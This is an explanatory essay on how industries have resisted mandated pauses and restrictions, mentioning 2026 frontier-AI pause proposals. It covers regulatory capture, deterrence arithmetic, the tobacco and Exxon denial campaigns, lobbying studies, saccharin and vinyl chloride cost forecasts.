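# Industry opposition to mandated development pauses, and what has forced compliance in past cases

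## What is a mandated pause, and what counts as forcing compliance?

A mandated pause, or moratorium, is a binding order to stop an activity for a set time or until a stated condition is met. Legislatures, government agencies and courts can issue one. It can apply to making, selling or using a product, or to the research that leads to it. Governments have imposed pauses and related restrictions on manufacturers, chemical producers, energy companies and banks, and these industries have usually fought them. The same conflict has returned in 2026 over proposals for a binding pause in developing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

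Compliance is a real change in what a company does, as the rule requires. Someone has to bring that change about, whether an inspector, a judge, workers who refuse to continue, a competitor with a safer product, or the company's own accountants. In paper compliance, a company passes a rule's test or completes its paperwork while continuing the forbidden conduct.

### Pauses, bans and their neighbours

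A mandated pause stops an activity until a set date or until a condition is met. For example, a health inspector may close a restaurant kitchen, which can reopen once the owner gets rid of the rats. A ban, such as a country forbidding the sale of fireworks to the public, has no end date or condition for lifting it. A phase-out reduces an activity or product to zero in steps on a binding schedule. A city might give supermarkets three years to stop handing out plastic bags and lower the permitted number each year. A safety standard lets an activity continue under conditions, as when carmakers may sell any number of cars as long as each has seat belts.

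A voluntary halt can look the same to outsiders as a mandated pause, but nobody can punish a company for ending it. For example, a bakery that withdraws a loaf after complaints is free to sell it again the next morning.

These categories overlap in practice. A standard that no existing product can meet acts as a pause until engineers develop one that does, and a pause whose condition nobody can satisfy acts as a ban. The effect of a pause therefore depends heavily on who decides whether its condition has been met, and companies have good reason to fight over who that is as hard as over the order itself.

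It also matters whether an order stops development, sale or use. If a council forbids a café to sell a new dish, it stops sale, but the cook can keep improving the recipe in the kitchen. If the council forbids the cook to try out the recipe at all, it stops development. A school that bans phones in class stops use without restricting the makers or the shops. Sales are fairly easy to police because they happen in front of customers, whereas development happens in private. A company under a sales pause can also keep learning, so it can resume at full strength on the day the order lapses.

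Several other legal tools recur in these disputes. Approval before sale means that a company may not sell or use a product until an authority has certified it. An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something, and anyone who disobeys it can be penalized for contempt. Liability is the duty to pay for harm, which injured people enforce by suing afterward. Preemption, by contrast, is when a higher level of government bars lower levels from making their own rules, so an industry that has lost in a state or city can try to win nationally.

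### Why companies resist

Money is the most obvious reason for industry opposition, but it alone does not explain why a handful of companies can so often prevail over a public that stands to gain more than they lose. *The Logic of Collective Action*, by the economist Mancur Olson (1965), gives the standard explanation. People in a large group usually don't act on a common interest, because each person's effort makes little difference and each enjoys the result whether or not they helped. They need coercion or a separate reward for taking part.

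For example, suppose a pause costs each of five companies $100 million and prevents $10 of harm to each of 100 million people. The public gains $1 billion and the companies lose $500 million, so the pause is worth having. Yet each company could sensibly spend tens of millions of dollars to defeat it, while no citizen has reason to spend more than $10 defending it.

Most industries resemble the five companies. Olson cited a count of 421 trade associations in metal products, of which 153 had fewer than 20 members. Groups that small can organise voluntarily, and a few big firms often pay much of the costs. Olson also argued that business as a whole is a large, poorly organised group, a qualification that people who cite him tend to omit. The National Association of Manufacturers, a lobby for American industry as a whole, spent as much as $5.5 million a year on politics and still failed to stop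 measures it opposed. On this account, an industry is strongest on questions that concern only that industry, and weaker once the whole country takes sides.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson turned the point into a typology, which The Regulatory Review's *Jim Wilson* (2012) summarises. Costs and benefits can each be concentrated or diffuse, which gives four kinds of politics. A pause that protects the public at an industry's expense has diffuse benefits and concentrated costs, a combination Wilson called entrepreneurial. The name fits because someone has to mobilise people who would otherwise not act.

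Winning the vote does not settle the matter either, because the industry keeps dealing with the regulator long after the public has lost interest. Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and runs mainly for its benefit. A legislator who denies favours to ten large industries will face ten well-funded efforts to replace him, while voters who each lose a little have too little at stake even to learn of the loss. One of his examples was the weight limits that American states set on trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to the roads. Texas and Louisiana allowed trucks that served only one railway station to carry 14,000 pounds, but limited trucks that served two or more, and so competed with the trains, to 7,000 pounds.

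This is called regulatory capture, in which a regulator or rule comes to serve the companies it exists to restrain. Stigler never used the phrase in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. He also claimed too much. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket, an online publication of the University of Chicago, lists overclaiming first among the article's five core weaknesses, with the "as a rule" sentence as the main example. Wilson thought capture theory misguided and, according to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, sent students into government agencies in the late 1970s to test it. Stigler's truck figures came out as he predicted, but more than half of the estimated effects in his study of occupational licensing were statistically insignificant.

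Stigler allowed for "onerous" rules that an industry would never choose, but treated them as exceptions. A pause that stops every producer looks like one of these. Established producers might welcome a pause that stops newcomers but lets them go on selling, since in Stigler's account control over the entry of rivals is among the main things industries want from the state. Even a rule that protects the public can favor some firms over others. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman: the cost of proving a new drug safe and effective is a far heavier burden for small innovators than for large firms, and the bank rules that the United States adopted in 2010 led many smaller banks to leave the business. Even when an industry opposes a restriction, therefore, the restriction may ruin some of its members and benefit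 others.

The remaining reason companies resist a pause is that they cannot recover the lost time, whereas they can pay a fine and carry on. If a firm leads its rivals by six months and a 180-day pause binds that firm alone, it loses its lead while still paying wages, rent and loans. A pause that binds all rivals equally removes most of this harm and leaves only the lost income. A company may therefore sincerely support a general pause but refuse to stop alone, and it will point to any competitor, at home or abroad, that the order does not cover.

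Companies can also dispute the reason for an order. Sometimes they honestly disagree about the evidence. The term "denial campaign" covers only organised public efforts to dispute a hazard that the company acknowledges in its own records.

### When breaking the rule pays

Suppose the order survives all this and takes effect. Whether a company obeys is then partly a matter of arithmetic, which the economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, set out in an essay that first appeared in 1968. A person offends, on his account, if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Write *Y* for the gain from the offence, *p* for the chance of detection and punishment, and *f* for the penalty. An offender who escapes keeps *Y*, and an offender whom the authorities catch keeps *Y* minus *f*. For a company that cares only about average returns, the expected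 result is *Y* − *pf*, so breaking the rule pays whenever

*Y* > *p* × *f*.

A hypothetical company that earns $10 million a day from a product would earn $1.8 billion by ignoring a 180-day pause. If the chance of detection is 30%, the penalty would have to exceed $6 billion ($1.8 billion divided by 0.3) for ignoring the order to lose money on average. A fine equal to all the illegal earnings would fall $4.2 billion short.

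Thirty per cent is a fair guess. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) estimated how much fraud in large American companies comes to light, using the collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal. Andersen's former clients suddenly had new auditors, journalists and short-sellers examining their books, and frauds that had begun earlier surfaced among them more often than among other companies. From the difference, they concluded that only about a third of frauds come out in normal times, with a plausible range of 24% to 45%. With that range, the necessary penalty in the invented example is between $4 billion and $7.5 billion. Accounting fraud is an imperfect stand-in for a broken stop order, because some violations, such as a smoking chimney, are visible to anyone, while work in a locked laboratory may be harder to check than a balance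 sheet.

Raising the chance of detection deters violations just as raising the fine does, so at a 90% chance the necessary fine drops to $2 billion. In Becker's model, if offenders are indifferent to risk, a government that wants to save money should instead use few inspectors and very large fines. But he noted that people with experience of the courts generally think the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity, which in his model implies that offenders prefer risk.

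Bankruptcy also limits how much a fine can deter a company. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identified two weaknesses in liability as a control on risk: a party may be unable to pay in full for the harm, and it may never be sued. The first also applies to fines. If the invented company is worth $2 billion, it can lose no more than that, however large the statutory fine. At a 30% chance of detection, its expected penalty is at most $600 million, against a gain of $1.8 billion. Managers make the company's decisions, and their interests can differ from the shareholders'. Dyck and his co-authors observe that managers who own little of the stock may break the law even when shareholders can expect to lose by it.

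When a company needs approval before it can sell, it does not start making the $10 million a day until the authority signs, so the regulator no longer has to catch the company and take the money back. The company could still sell without a certificate, but any customer or customs officer can ask to see one, so *p* for open sale is close to 1. A month of delay, which is worth $300 million to the company in an ordinary enforcement case, instead costs it that amount, giving it a strong reason to hand over its data quickly.

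The company is then tempted to fake its test results. If it does, it collects the full gain, and *p* becomes the chance that somebody discovers the fake, which may be small. Requiring approval before sale therefore works well against open defiance but is vulnerable to companies that comply only on paper. By itself, it also does not restrict development or products that a company uses only on its own premises.

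### Who made them stop?

When a company stops, several people usually claim the credit. The effective source of compliance is the actor or pressure without which the company would have continued. Nobody can observe what the company would otherwise have done, but three tests help: what changed just before the company's conduct did, what happened when the pressure lifted, and what the company wrote in its own records.

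Suppose a paint factory stops using a toxic solvent in June. The regulator fined it in January, a cheaper substitute came on the market in April, and the workers refused to handle the drums in May. Refitting a factory takes months, so the managers may have decided in February in response to the fine, even though the timing suggests that the workers' refusal forced the change.

If a new government abolishes the fine the following year and the factory does not go back to the solvent, that is evidence against the fine having caused the change. It is only moderate evidence, because the company has already paid for the new equipment and would have to pay again to switch back. A return to the solvent would be much stronger evidence that the fine had caused the change. If the factory started using it again within weeks of the repeal, it would be hard to argue that it had stopped because of the workers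 or the substitute.

The board's minutes may settle whether the company was forced. If they record in April that the substitute saves money on every litre, the company acted in its own interest, and the regulator and the workers were pressing for a change it already wanted. Minutes can mislead too, because managers who expect a lawsuit write with the judge in mind. A memo that embarrasses its author is more reliable evidence than a press release.

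Sometimes forcing compliance takes several actors. A worker photographs the drums, a newspaper prints the picture, the regulator goes to court and a judge grants an injunction. If any of them fails to act, the solvent stays. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) found that employees, journalists and industry regulators detected many of the frauds reported in large American companies between 1996 and 2004, and that detection did not rely mainly on investors, auditors or the federal securities regulator. In Becker's terms, some people supply the probability of being caught (*p*) and others supply the punishment (*f*). A judge's fine may end the conduct, but at the odds above it deters nobody if employees keep quiet.

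All three tests depend on documents, which have survived unevenly. Lawsuits force companies to hand over internal memos that historians would otherwise never see, and trials leave transcripts, exhibits and judgments. A company that complains about a new regulation but changes its process leaves almost no record. The best-known cases are therefore disproportionately ones that ended in court, especially those in which a company had something to hide. Anyone who generalises from them will overestimate how much judges and concealment matter.

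The 2023 fraud study faced a related problem. It could count only detected frauds, so it estimated the total by dividing that number by the chance of detection. By this estimate, about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in a given year, far more than the detected cases suggest. The correction was possible only because Andersen's clients happened to come under sudden scrutiny, and historians of industrial restrictions can seldom count on a similar accident. Their record omits both companies that broke an order undetected and companies that obeyed without fuss. Quiet compliance would show up in inspection reports, permit registers and production figures.

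## How do industries fight restrictions on their products?

Companies that oppose a restriction usually start by disputing that their product is dangerous, because if they win that argument they don't need another. If they lose it, they can say that the evidence is inconclusive, pay for their own research, predict financial ruin, promise to regulate themselves, or warn that foreign competitors will take their business. Meanwhile, they look for a legislature, agency or court that is more likely to side with them. Third Bit's *Regulation Works*, a blog essay on tobacco, cars, medicines and polluted rivers, describes a similar sequence, which ends with companies accepting the rule after finding that it costs less than they predicted. The essay draws on cases in which governments eventually acted, so it cannot show how often the companies' objections were justified.

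### The usual methods

Companies can dispute a hazard most easily when the harm is slow and spread across many people. Investigators can trace a boiler explosion to a failed valve, but lung cancer can appear decades after the first cigarette and also occurs in people who never smoked. The evidence that a product causes this kind of harm has to come from statistics about large groups, and a company can nearly always suggest another explanation for a statistical pattern.

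A company can delay a restriction by demanding certainty that its product is harmful, without having to show that the product is safe. Suppose a restriction would cost $1 billion and would prevent $10 billion of harm if the product is dangerous. The expected benefit of the restriction exceeds its cost if the chance that the product is dangerous is above 10%. If the company persuades the government to wait for proof, it raises the threshold for acting from 10% to nearly 100% and can keep selling the product in the meantime.

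Companies that fund research can influence the conclusions without falsifying anything. They might pay for ten studies of air pollution and lung cancer and none of smoking, or leave an unwelcome result unpublished. Unfinished studies also give them a reason to ask for more time. When a company predicts that a rule will ruin it, regulators can seldom check the figures before the rule takes effect, because the company knows its own costs far better than they do.

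With a voluntary code, the government gets some improvement without a fight but cannot enforce it. Legislators who believe an industry is dealing with a problem also have less reason to pass a law.

An industry's warning that restrictions will help foreign rivals is sometimes correct. If a country closes its dye factories and its shops then import the same dye, the country loses jobs without removing the hazard. A government that bans the sale of a product can apply the ban to imports, because customs officers can inspect them. It cannot apply a pause to research in another country, so the warning is a stronger argument against a pause in development than against a ban on sales.

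An industry can try to move a decision to a higher level of government, as with preemption, or to a different kind of authority. Australia passed a law in 2011 that removed logos from cigarette packs. Tobacco companies challenged it in the High Court and lost in August 2012. Philip Morris also took the dispute to international arbitrators under an investment treaty between Australia and Hong Kong, after rearranging its holdings so that a Hong Kong subsidiary owned its Australian business. The arbitrators dismissed the claim in 2015 because the company had reorganised in order to use the treaty, as Third Bit recounts. The case did not delay the Australian law, which took effect in December 2012, but other governments considering the same law had to allow for the risk of a similar claim.

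Some companies try to discredit their critics. After the lawyer Ralph Nader published a book on dangerous cars in 1965, General Motors hired private detectives to look for damaging material about him. The company's president had to apologise before the Senate, and Congress passed a car safety law in 1966.

### The tobacco campaign

In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill reported that lung cancer patients in London hospitals had smoked at much higher rates than patients without the disease. By late 1953 Americans were reading about experiments that linked tobacco to cancer in mice. That December the heads of the largest American tobacco companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York with Hill & Knowlton, a public relations firm, to plan a response. The meeting led to the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. According to the Tobacco Tactics page *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*, Hill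 & Knowlton ran the committee and housed it one floor below its own offices in the Empire State Building.

The companies announced the committee on 4 January 1954 in a full-page advertisement, *A Frank Statement To Cigarette Smokers* (1954), which they placed in more than 400 newspapers with an estimated 43 million readers. The sponsors included tobacco growers and warehouse associations as well as Philip Morris, American Tobacco and Brown & Williamson. They wrote that the mouse experiments were not conclusive, that lung cancer had many possible causes, and that there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes". They also argued that the statistics against cigarettes could apply equally to many other aspects of modern life. They said they believed their own product was "not injurious to health" but offered no proof.

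They also promised to cooperate closely with public health authorities and to pay for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health". The research would be under a scientist of national reputation and a board of advisers with no interest in the cigarette business. On a single newspaper page, they disputed the hazard, demanded proof, offered industry research and made a voluntary commitment.

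Some of this was reasonable in January 1954. An experiment on mice does not prove that smoke causes cancer in human lungs, and the advertisement could have opened an honest inquiry if the companies had published whatever the research found and acted on it. Internal documents that emerged later show that they did not. People in the industry doubted the scientific value of the committee's programme, and companies often withheld findings against smoking. Addison Yeaman, the general counsel of Brown & Williamson, wrote in a 1963 internal memo that nicotine was addictive and that selling it was the company's business.

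In 1964 the US Surgeon General reported that smoking caused lung cancer. The industry renamed its committee the Council for Tobacco Research that year, as the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Blowing Smoke* notes, and kept it going. A 1969 internal memo at Brown & Williamson included the line "Doubt is our product". Its writer explained that doubt was the best way to compete with the facts the public already had in mind. The company only needed smokers to think that scientists still disagreed, not to believe that cigarettes were safe.

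In 1994, three decades after Yeaman's memo, the heads of seven American tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. The companies agreed to disband the organisations behind the campaign only in 1998, when they settled lawsuits by 46 states.

Nobody can say how many people the campaign kept smoking, because cigarettes are addictive and many smokers would have carried on whatever they read. The evidence about the companies' intentions is much stronger because it comes from their own files.

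### Measuring the gap at Exxon

Historians of tobacco compare companies' memos with their public statements, and readers have to judge how far apart the two are. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) quantifies one side of such a comparison. Scientists at the oil company Exxon, later ExxonMobil, had forecast how much the planet would warm, and by 2019 enough time had passed to check most of the forecasts.

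The researchers collected 32 internal documents from between 1977 and 2002, along with 72 peer-reviewed papers by company scientists. Seven of the internal memos and five of the published papers contained a total of 16 temperature projections. Company scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of the projections, usually with academic partners, and had taken the other four from outside research.

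The researchers compared each projection with the temperatures that followed and counted it as accurate if the 95% confidence interval of the difference included zero, meaning that statistical uncertainty could account for the gap. By this test, 10 of the 16 projections (63%) were accurate. A projection can also be wrong because future emissions were misjudged, even if the climate model is sound. To allow for this, the researchers also compared warming relative to the extra heat that greenhouse gases trap, which raised the count to 12 of 16 (75%). Some of the 16 were high, middle and low versions of the same forecast. Counting each graph or table once, 10 of 12 (83%) were accurate on the first measure and 9 of 12 (75%) on the second.

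They also gave each projection a skill score, which compares its errors with those of a forecast of no change. A perfect forecast scores 100%, and one that does worse than assuming no change scores below zero. On temperature over time, the 16 projections averaged 67%, while 18 academic and government models from the same era averaged 69%. The forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%. On average, the company's scientists predicted 0.20°C of warming per decade, and the academic and government models predicted 0.19°C.

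In public, Exxon's leaders described the science very differently. A 1988 internal memo set out a strategy to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions". In 1999 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, called climate projections unproven or "sheer speculation". His successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that nobody really knew how the climate at 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from the climate at 450, because the models were not good enough. An Exxon projection from 1982 had put the difference at 1.3°C. That projection apparently came from forecasting work run by the company's planning department.

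The study's error ranges are better evidence of what Exxon knew than its better-known accuracy figures, because no manager in 1982 could have known that a forecast would still look right in 2019. The company's scientists put their average uncertainty at about 21%, close to the 16% of independent academics, and never suggested that human-caused warming might not happen. Exxon circulated the 1982 projection widely among its managers. It also let its scientists publish some of their work, including five of the twelve documents in the study, while its executives contradicted them.

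Supran and colleagues are not neutral. They disclose that two of them gave expert input to lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns urging investors to sell their oil shares. The Rockefeller Family Fund helped pay for the study. But other scientists can repeat the calculations because they rest on public documents and temperature records.

### What lobbying achieves

Companies also lobby legislators directly. Two economic studies have estimated how much this affects a proposal's outcome, and their estimates differ by a factor of 260.

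Kang (2016), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, studied every energy policy that came before the US Congress in 2007 and 2008. She tracked individual policies because a bill can fail while parts of it survive. For example, a tax credit for solar panels failed with one energy bill but became law as part of the 2008 bank bailout. Of the 538 policies she found in 445 bills, Congress enacted 45. She modelled lobbying as a contest among four coalitions (coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewables), each choosing how much to spend for or against a policy.

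On average, lobbying changed a policy's chance of becoming law by 0.05 percentage points. One reason is that spending has little effect. A group lobbying alone would have to spend at least $3 million to change that chance by 1.2 points. Another reason is that opposing coalitions cancelled out about a fifth of each other's effect. Yet Kang estimated that this spending returned 137% to 152% on average. A policy was worth more than $500 million on average to a group with a stake in it, so a 1.2-point change was worth at least $6 million, about twice the $3 million minimum. Companies can therefore have good reason to spend heavily on lobbying that rarely changes the outcome.

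The estimates in *Lobbying can have a small effect on policy enactment* (Kang, 2015) depend on its model. Lobbyists report their total spending but not how much they spend on each policy, so Kang inferred the split by assuming that each coalition spends until another dollar would bring back only a dollar. The model did not include environmental groups. Kang also pointed out that she measured only what happened to policies that someone had introduced, so her data would not show whether an industry's presence in Washington discourages legislators from proposing restrictions at all.

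*The social cost of lobbying over climate policy* (Meng and Rode, 2019) examines the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have capped American greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. The bill passed the House of Representatives in 2009 and failed in the Senate in 2010. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying on it.

Meng and Rode used a betting market on the bill's passage to estimate which companies stood to gain or lose, rather than relying on the companies' own claims. When the odds of passage rose, they checked which companies' shares went up or down. They then compared these expected gains and losses with each company's lobbying. Gabbatiss (2019) reported in *Lobbying against key US climate regulation 'cost society $60bn', study finds* that companies expecting to lose, among them Marathon Oil, Ford and Walmart, influenced the outcome more than those expecting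 to gain, although the two sides spent comparable sums. Using a model of the contest, Meng and Rode calculated that lobbying as a whole cut the bill's chances by 13 percentage points, from 55% to 42% according to *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, a page from the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago. Earlier work had put the climate damage from the bill's failure at $467 billion, and 13% of that is about $60 billion.

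The 13-point figure is a model's estimate of how much lobbying contributed to the bill's failure, since nobody could observe the same Senate without lobbyists. Meng, in *Political lobbying and climate policy*, lists other reasons people often give for the failure: the death of Senator Edward Kennedy, which cost the Democrats their filibuster-proof majority, President Obama's decision to put health care first, and the rise of the Tea Party. The data also don't show why the companies that stood to lose lobbied more effectively. Not every company opposed the bill. General Electric, one of the biggest spenders, stood to gain from it, and *Corporate Climate Lobbying* (2024) notes more generally that some corporate lobbying supports stricter climate law.

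The two results are compatible. Most of the 538 policies Kang studied never reached a vote, so their chance of passing was already close to zero and lobbying could not lower it much. Waxman-Markey had a roughly even chance of passing and affected companies across the economy. A serious proposal for a mandated pause would resemble it more closely, with very high stakes and most of the affected companies expecting to lose. If losers generally lobby more effectively, supporters of a pause could match the industry's spending and still have less influence. Meng and Rode suggest softening the opposition by giving more free emission permits to companies that expect losses. A pause might similarly compensate companies for some of their lost income, though voters may dislike paying a company to stop something dangerous.

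### When the objectors had a point

Saccharin, an artificial sweetener, shows why a regulator cannot treat every objection as denial. In March 1977 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed to ban it after a Canadian study found cancer in rats that ate large amounts. The agency had little choice, because the Delaney clause in American food law said that no additive that caused cancer in people or animals could count as safe, however small the risk or large the benefit. The FDA had already banned cyclamate, a rival sweetener, in 1969, so a saccharin ban would have left diabetics and dieters with no calorie-free sugar substitute.

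Opponents of the saccharin ban objected to the high doses used in the rat studies. Defenders had a reasonable answer, set out in Science for the People's *Sack Saccharin*. If cancer risk is proportional to dose, a small group on a high dose will develop about as many cancers as a group a thousand times larger on a thousandth of the dose. Scientists can't feed sweetener to millions of rats, so they raise the dose instead. But the argument assumes that risk is proportional to dose and that rats and people respond in the same way.

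In April 1977 the FDA offered to allow saccharin as tablets or powder but not in prepared food and drink. Congress was more sympathetic to the industry and its customers. The *Saccharin Study and Labeling Act* (1977), which became law that November, barred the government for 18 months from restricting saccharin on the basis of existing cancer studies. It also ordered new studies, preferably by the National Academy of Sciences, and required labels to warn that saccharin had caused cancer in laboratory animals. This was also a mandated pause, but it applied to the regulator. Congress kept renewing it, according to American Heritage's *FDA Targets Saccharine*, and the FDA formally withdrew its proposal in 1991.

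Later research supported the objectors. Sodium saccharin causes bladder tumours in rats through a mechanism that depends on the composition of their urine, which differs from that of human urine. According to OEHHA, California's environmental health hazard office, the International Agency for Research on Cancer concluded in 1999 that this mechanism was not relevant to people. The federal government removed saccharin from its list of suspected carcinogens in 2000, and Congress repealed the warning requirements in 1996 and 2000.

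Some scientists and campaigners continued to oppose taking saccharin off the federal list of anticipated carcinogens. CancerNetwork's *Panel Says to Keep Saccharin an 'Anticipated' Carcinogen* reported that in 1997 a federal advisory board voted 4–3 to keep it on the list, overruling two scientific review committees. In *Saccharin Should Not Have Been Delisted*, Michael Jacobson of the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, called the eventual removal a serious mistake, citing other animal studies and a study of people with bladder cancer. The FDA's original proposal was still reasonable. Kenneth Olden, who ran the institute that took saccharin off the list, told the Los Angeles Times that treating it as a likely human carcinogen had been prudent two decades earlier. Congress had allowed people to go on eating a suspected carcinogen for more than twenty years, and if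 the rat studies had correctly predicted the risk to humans, the delay would now look much like the one the tobacco companies won.

### Telling denial from an honest objection

A company's methods alone are not enough to tell whether it is acting honestly. Like the tobacco companies, saccharin's defenders disputed the hazard, asked for more research and took the decision to a friendlier authority. Being right does not prove honesty either, because a company could deny a hazard it privately believes in and turn out to be correct by luck.

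The best test of a company's honesty is to compare its public claims with its private records. Brown & Williamson's chief executive denied in 1994 that nicotine was addictive, though the company's lawyer had accepted that it was in 1963. The case against Exxon is strong but less simple, because a scientist's memo shows what the scientist thought, and executives may have sincerely distrusted it. But chief executives Lee Raymond and Rex Tillerson went beyond distrust when they dismissed climate models in general without telling the public what Exxon's own models had predicted.

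Companies' private records often come out only after years of litigation, so anyone judging an ongoing dispute needs other evidence. One useful sign is whether a company holds its own claims to the standard of proof it demands of its critics. The tobacco companies asked for proof that cigarettes caused cancer but offered only their belief that cigarettes did not harm health. Another sign is whether the company will say in advance what result would change its position, and whether it does change its position when that result arrives. The tobacco companies promised research in 1954 and were still disputing that smoking causes cancer long after the Surgeon General had accepted it.

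It also matters who controls the research and whether scientists without a stake share the objection. In the saccharin case, Congress gave the National Academy of Sciences the first chance to do the new studies, and agencies with no stake in selling the sweetener eventually cleared it. By contrast, a public relations firm ran the tobacco industry's committee. None of these signs is conclusive, since a company can hire independent scientists for show, and an honest company may refuse to publish data that would help its competitors. A regulator needs these signs less if it can demand internal test results before it decides.

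## Were the industries' warnings of ruin borne out?

Economists and government researchers have compared the forecast and actual costs of a few dozen American rules on pollution and workplace safety. They found that forecasts were too high more often than too low, and that the ruin industries predicted rarely came. But most of these rules let factories keep running, so the results are an imperfect guide to the cost of a pause.

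### Vinyl chloride

Vinyl chloride is a gas used to make polyvinyl chloride (PVC), the plastic in pipes, flooring and phonograph records. In the early 1970s about 1,500 Americans worked in plants that made the gas, and about 5,000 worked in plants that turned it into PVC resin, where workers often had to clean the reactors by hand. Thousands more shaped the resin into products.

The industry had early signs of danger, according to *Society of the Plastics Industry v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (2d Cir. 1975), the federal appeals court ruling that later settled the dispute. Dow Chemical found liver abnormalities in animals that breathed 100 parts per million (ppm), and in 1961 it recommended a limit of 50 ppm, but the rest of the industry stayed at 500. In January 1973 the companies learned that European researchers had found tumours in rats at 250 ppm, and they kept the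 result confidential until July.

Between September 1971 and December 1973, three men who had worked at B.F. Goodrich's PVC plant in Louisville, Kentucky, died of angiosarcoma, a liver cancer that occurs in no more than 20 to 30 Americans a year. The plant's doctor noticed the pattern, and the federal government learned of it in January 1974. By May, the known deaths in the industry had reached 13.

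The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency, cut the limit from 500 ppm to 50 in April 1974 as an emergency measure. Four days later a laboratory working for the industry reported the same cancer in mice at 50 ppm. OSHA then proposed to allow no detectable vinyl chloride, and in October it set a limit of 1 ppm averaged over eight hours, with peaks of up to 5 ppm for 15 minutes.

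Manufacturers said at OSHA's hearings that they could not meet the proposed vinyl chloride limit. A Tenneco vice president called it "unrealistic and impossible" and said that even a limit five times as high would take two to three years and at least $10 million to meet (Rolman, 1974, *Vinyl Chloride Costs On Safety Seen High*, Washington Post). Hooker Chemical predicted at least 50,000 job losses, according to the Cry Wolf Project, an advocacy site that collects such industry warnings. Goodyear said it would have to cut 2,000 of its own jobs if it stopped making resin. The industry's largest estimate, 2.2 million jobs lost, assumed that the limit would shut down all fabrication, which the Labor Department disputed. The head of the rubber workers' union supported the limit despite the risk to his members' jobs.

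The companies may well have believed their warnings. At a producers' meeting in Cleveland, Stauffer and Tenneco were considering an average limit of 25 ppm, and Pantasote expected to have a hard time meeting even that, according to the minutes (*Vinyl Chloride Safety Association Meeting*, 1974). OSHA's own consultant, Snell, concluded that PVC plants could not reliably get below an average of 10 to 15 ppm, and that removing all detectable vinyl chloride would raise the price of the gas from 7.41 to 12.71 cents a pound.

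The manufacturers sued OSHA, arguing that the evidence did not justify a 1 ppm limit and that no plant could meet it. In January 1975 the Second Circuit rejected all their claims. Tom Clark, a retired Supreme Court justice, wrote that they "simply need more faith in their own technological potentialities". The court moved the start date from 1 January to 1 April to give them time, and on 31 March the Supreme Court refused to delay it further, according to the case record at Leagle.

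Environmental Law Reporter's *OSHA Standards for Vinyl Chloride Plants Upheld* (1975) agreed that the medical evidence supported the limit but criticised the judges for paying little attention to whether the industry could meet it. The criticism was fair at the time, because the Labor Department had admitted that no manufacturer was known to have reached 1 ppm and that everyone's forecasts, including the unions', were largely guesswork.

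The plants met the limit within 18 months, although OSHA had allowed up to seven years for the engineering work. They mostly used the methods OSHA had expected: sealing leaks, improving ventilation, redesigning reactors and automating manual work. Within a year of the rule, companies were also selling a new "stripping" process, which removes leftover gas from the resin. It improved production and earned its developers licensing income. These findings come from *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of Congress. The study put the industry's total spending at $228 million to $278 million, about a quarter of the $1 billion that OSHA's consultant had forecast. The industry lost a little production capacity but showed little sign of financial strain.

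The rule allowed respirators where engineering fell short, so a plant could comply even if its air exceeded the limit. When NIOSH, the federal institute for research on workplace health, surveyed ten plants, it found some workers' exposures above 1 ppm. But the industry did not collapse as predicted. American companies made more than 5 billion pounds of PVC a year in the mid-1970s and about 15 billion by 2019, according to *Vinyl Industry Top-line Facts* (2019), a fact sheet from the Vinyl Institute, a trade body.

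### Forecasts against results

The Office of Technology Assessment examined eight OSHA rules, five on health hazards and three on accidents. Industries had argued that complying with six of them would be unworkable. For all of those six except the lead rule, companies complied without much trouble, and few left the business because of the rule. The table shows the five health rules, each for the industry the researchers studied.

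| Rule | Forecast cost | Cost found afterwards | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride (1974), gas and resin makers | About $1 billion in total | $228–278 million | Compliance was easier than expected, and a new process helped |
| Cotton dust (1978), textile mills | $280.3 million a year | $82.8 million a year | Mills were replacing old machinery anyway, and the new machines made less dust |
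| Lead (1978), scrap lead smelters | About $150 million in equipment | At most $20 million | Most smelters never installed the required controls |
| Ethylene oxide (1984), hospitals | $23.7 million a year | Somewhat more | Many hospitals went well below the limit |
| Formaldehyde (1987), metal foundries | $11.4 million a year | About $6 million a year | Foundries switched to resins with less formaldehyde |

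The sample is only eight rules, and the researchers chose mostly controversial ones. That choice makes the sample less representative but arguably a harder test, because people expected these rules to be expensive.

The forecasts in the table came from OSHA or its consultant. OSHA caused part of the error itself, because it had to convince judges that an industry could comply and so based its estimates on well-known methods such as ventilation, even when it knew of cheaper ones. It knew about low-formaldehyde resins, for example, but assumed that foundries would install fans and enclosures. Agencies also depend on companies for data. *Do Regulatory Agencies Overestimate the Compliance Costs of Their Regulations?*, a paper submitted to the White House budget office, points out that companies have an incentive to exaggerate the costs they report.

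Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000) found a less lopsided result in a larger comparison, *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, which covered 25 environmental and workplace rules. Forecasts of total cost were too high for 12 of the rules and too low for 6.

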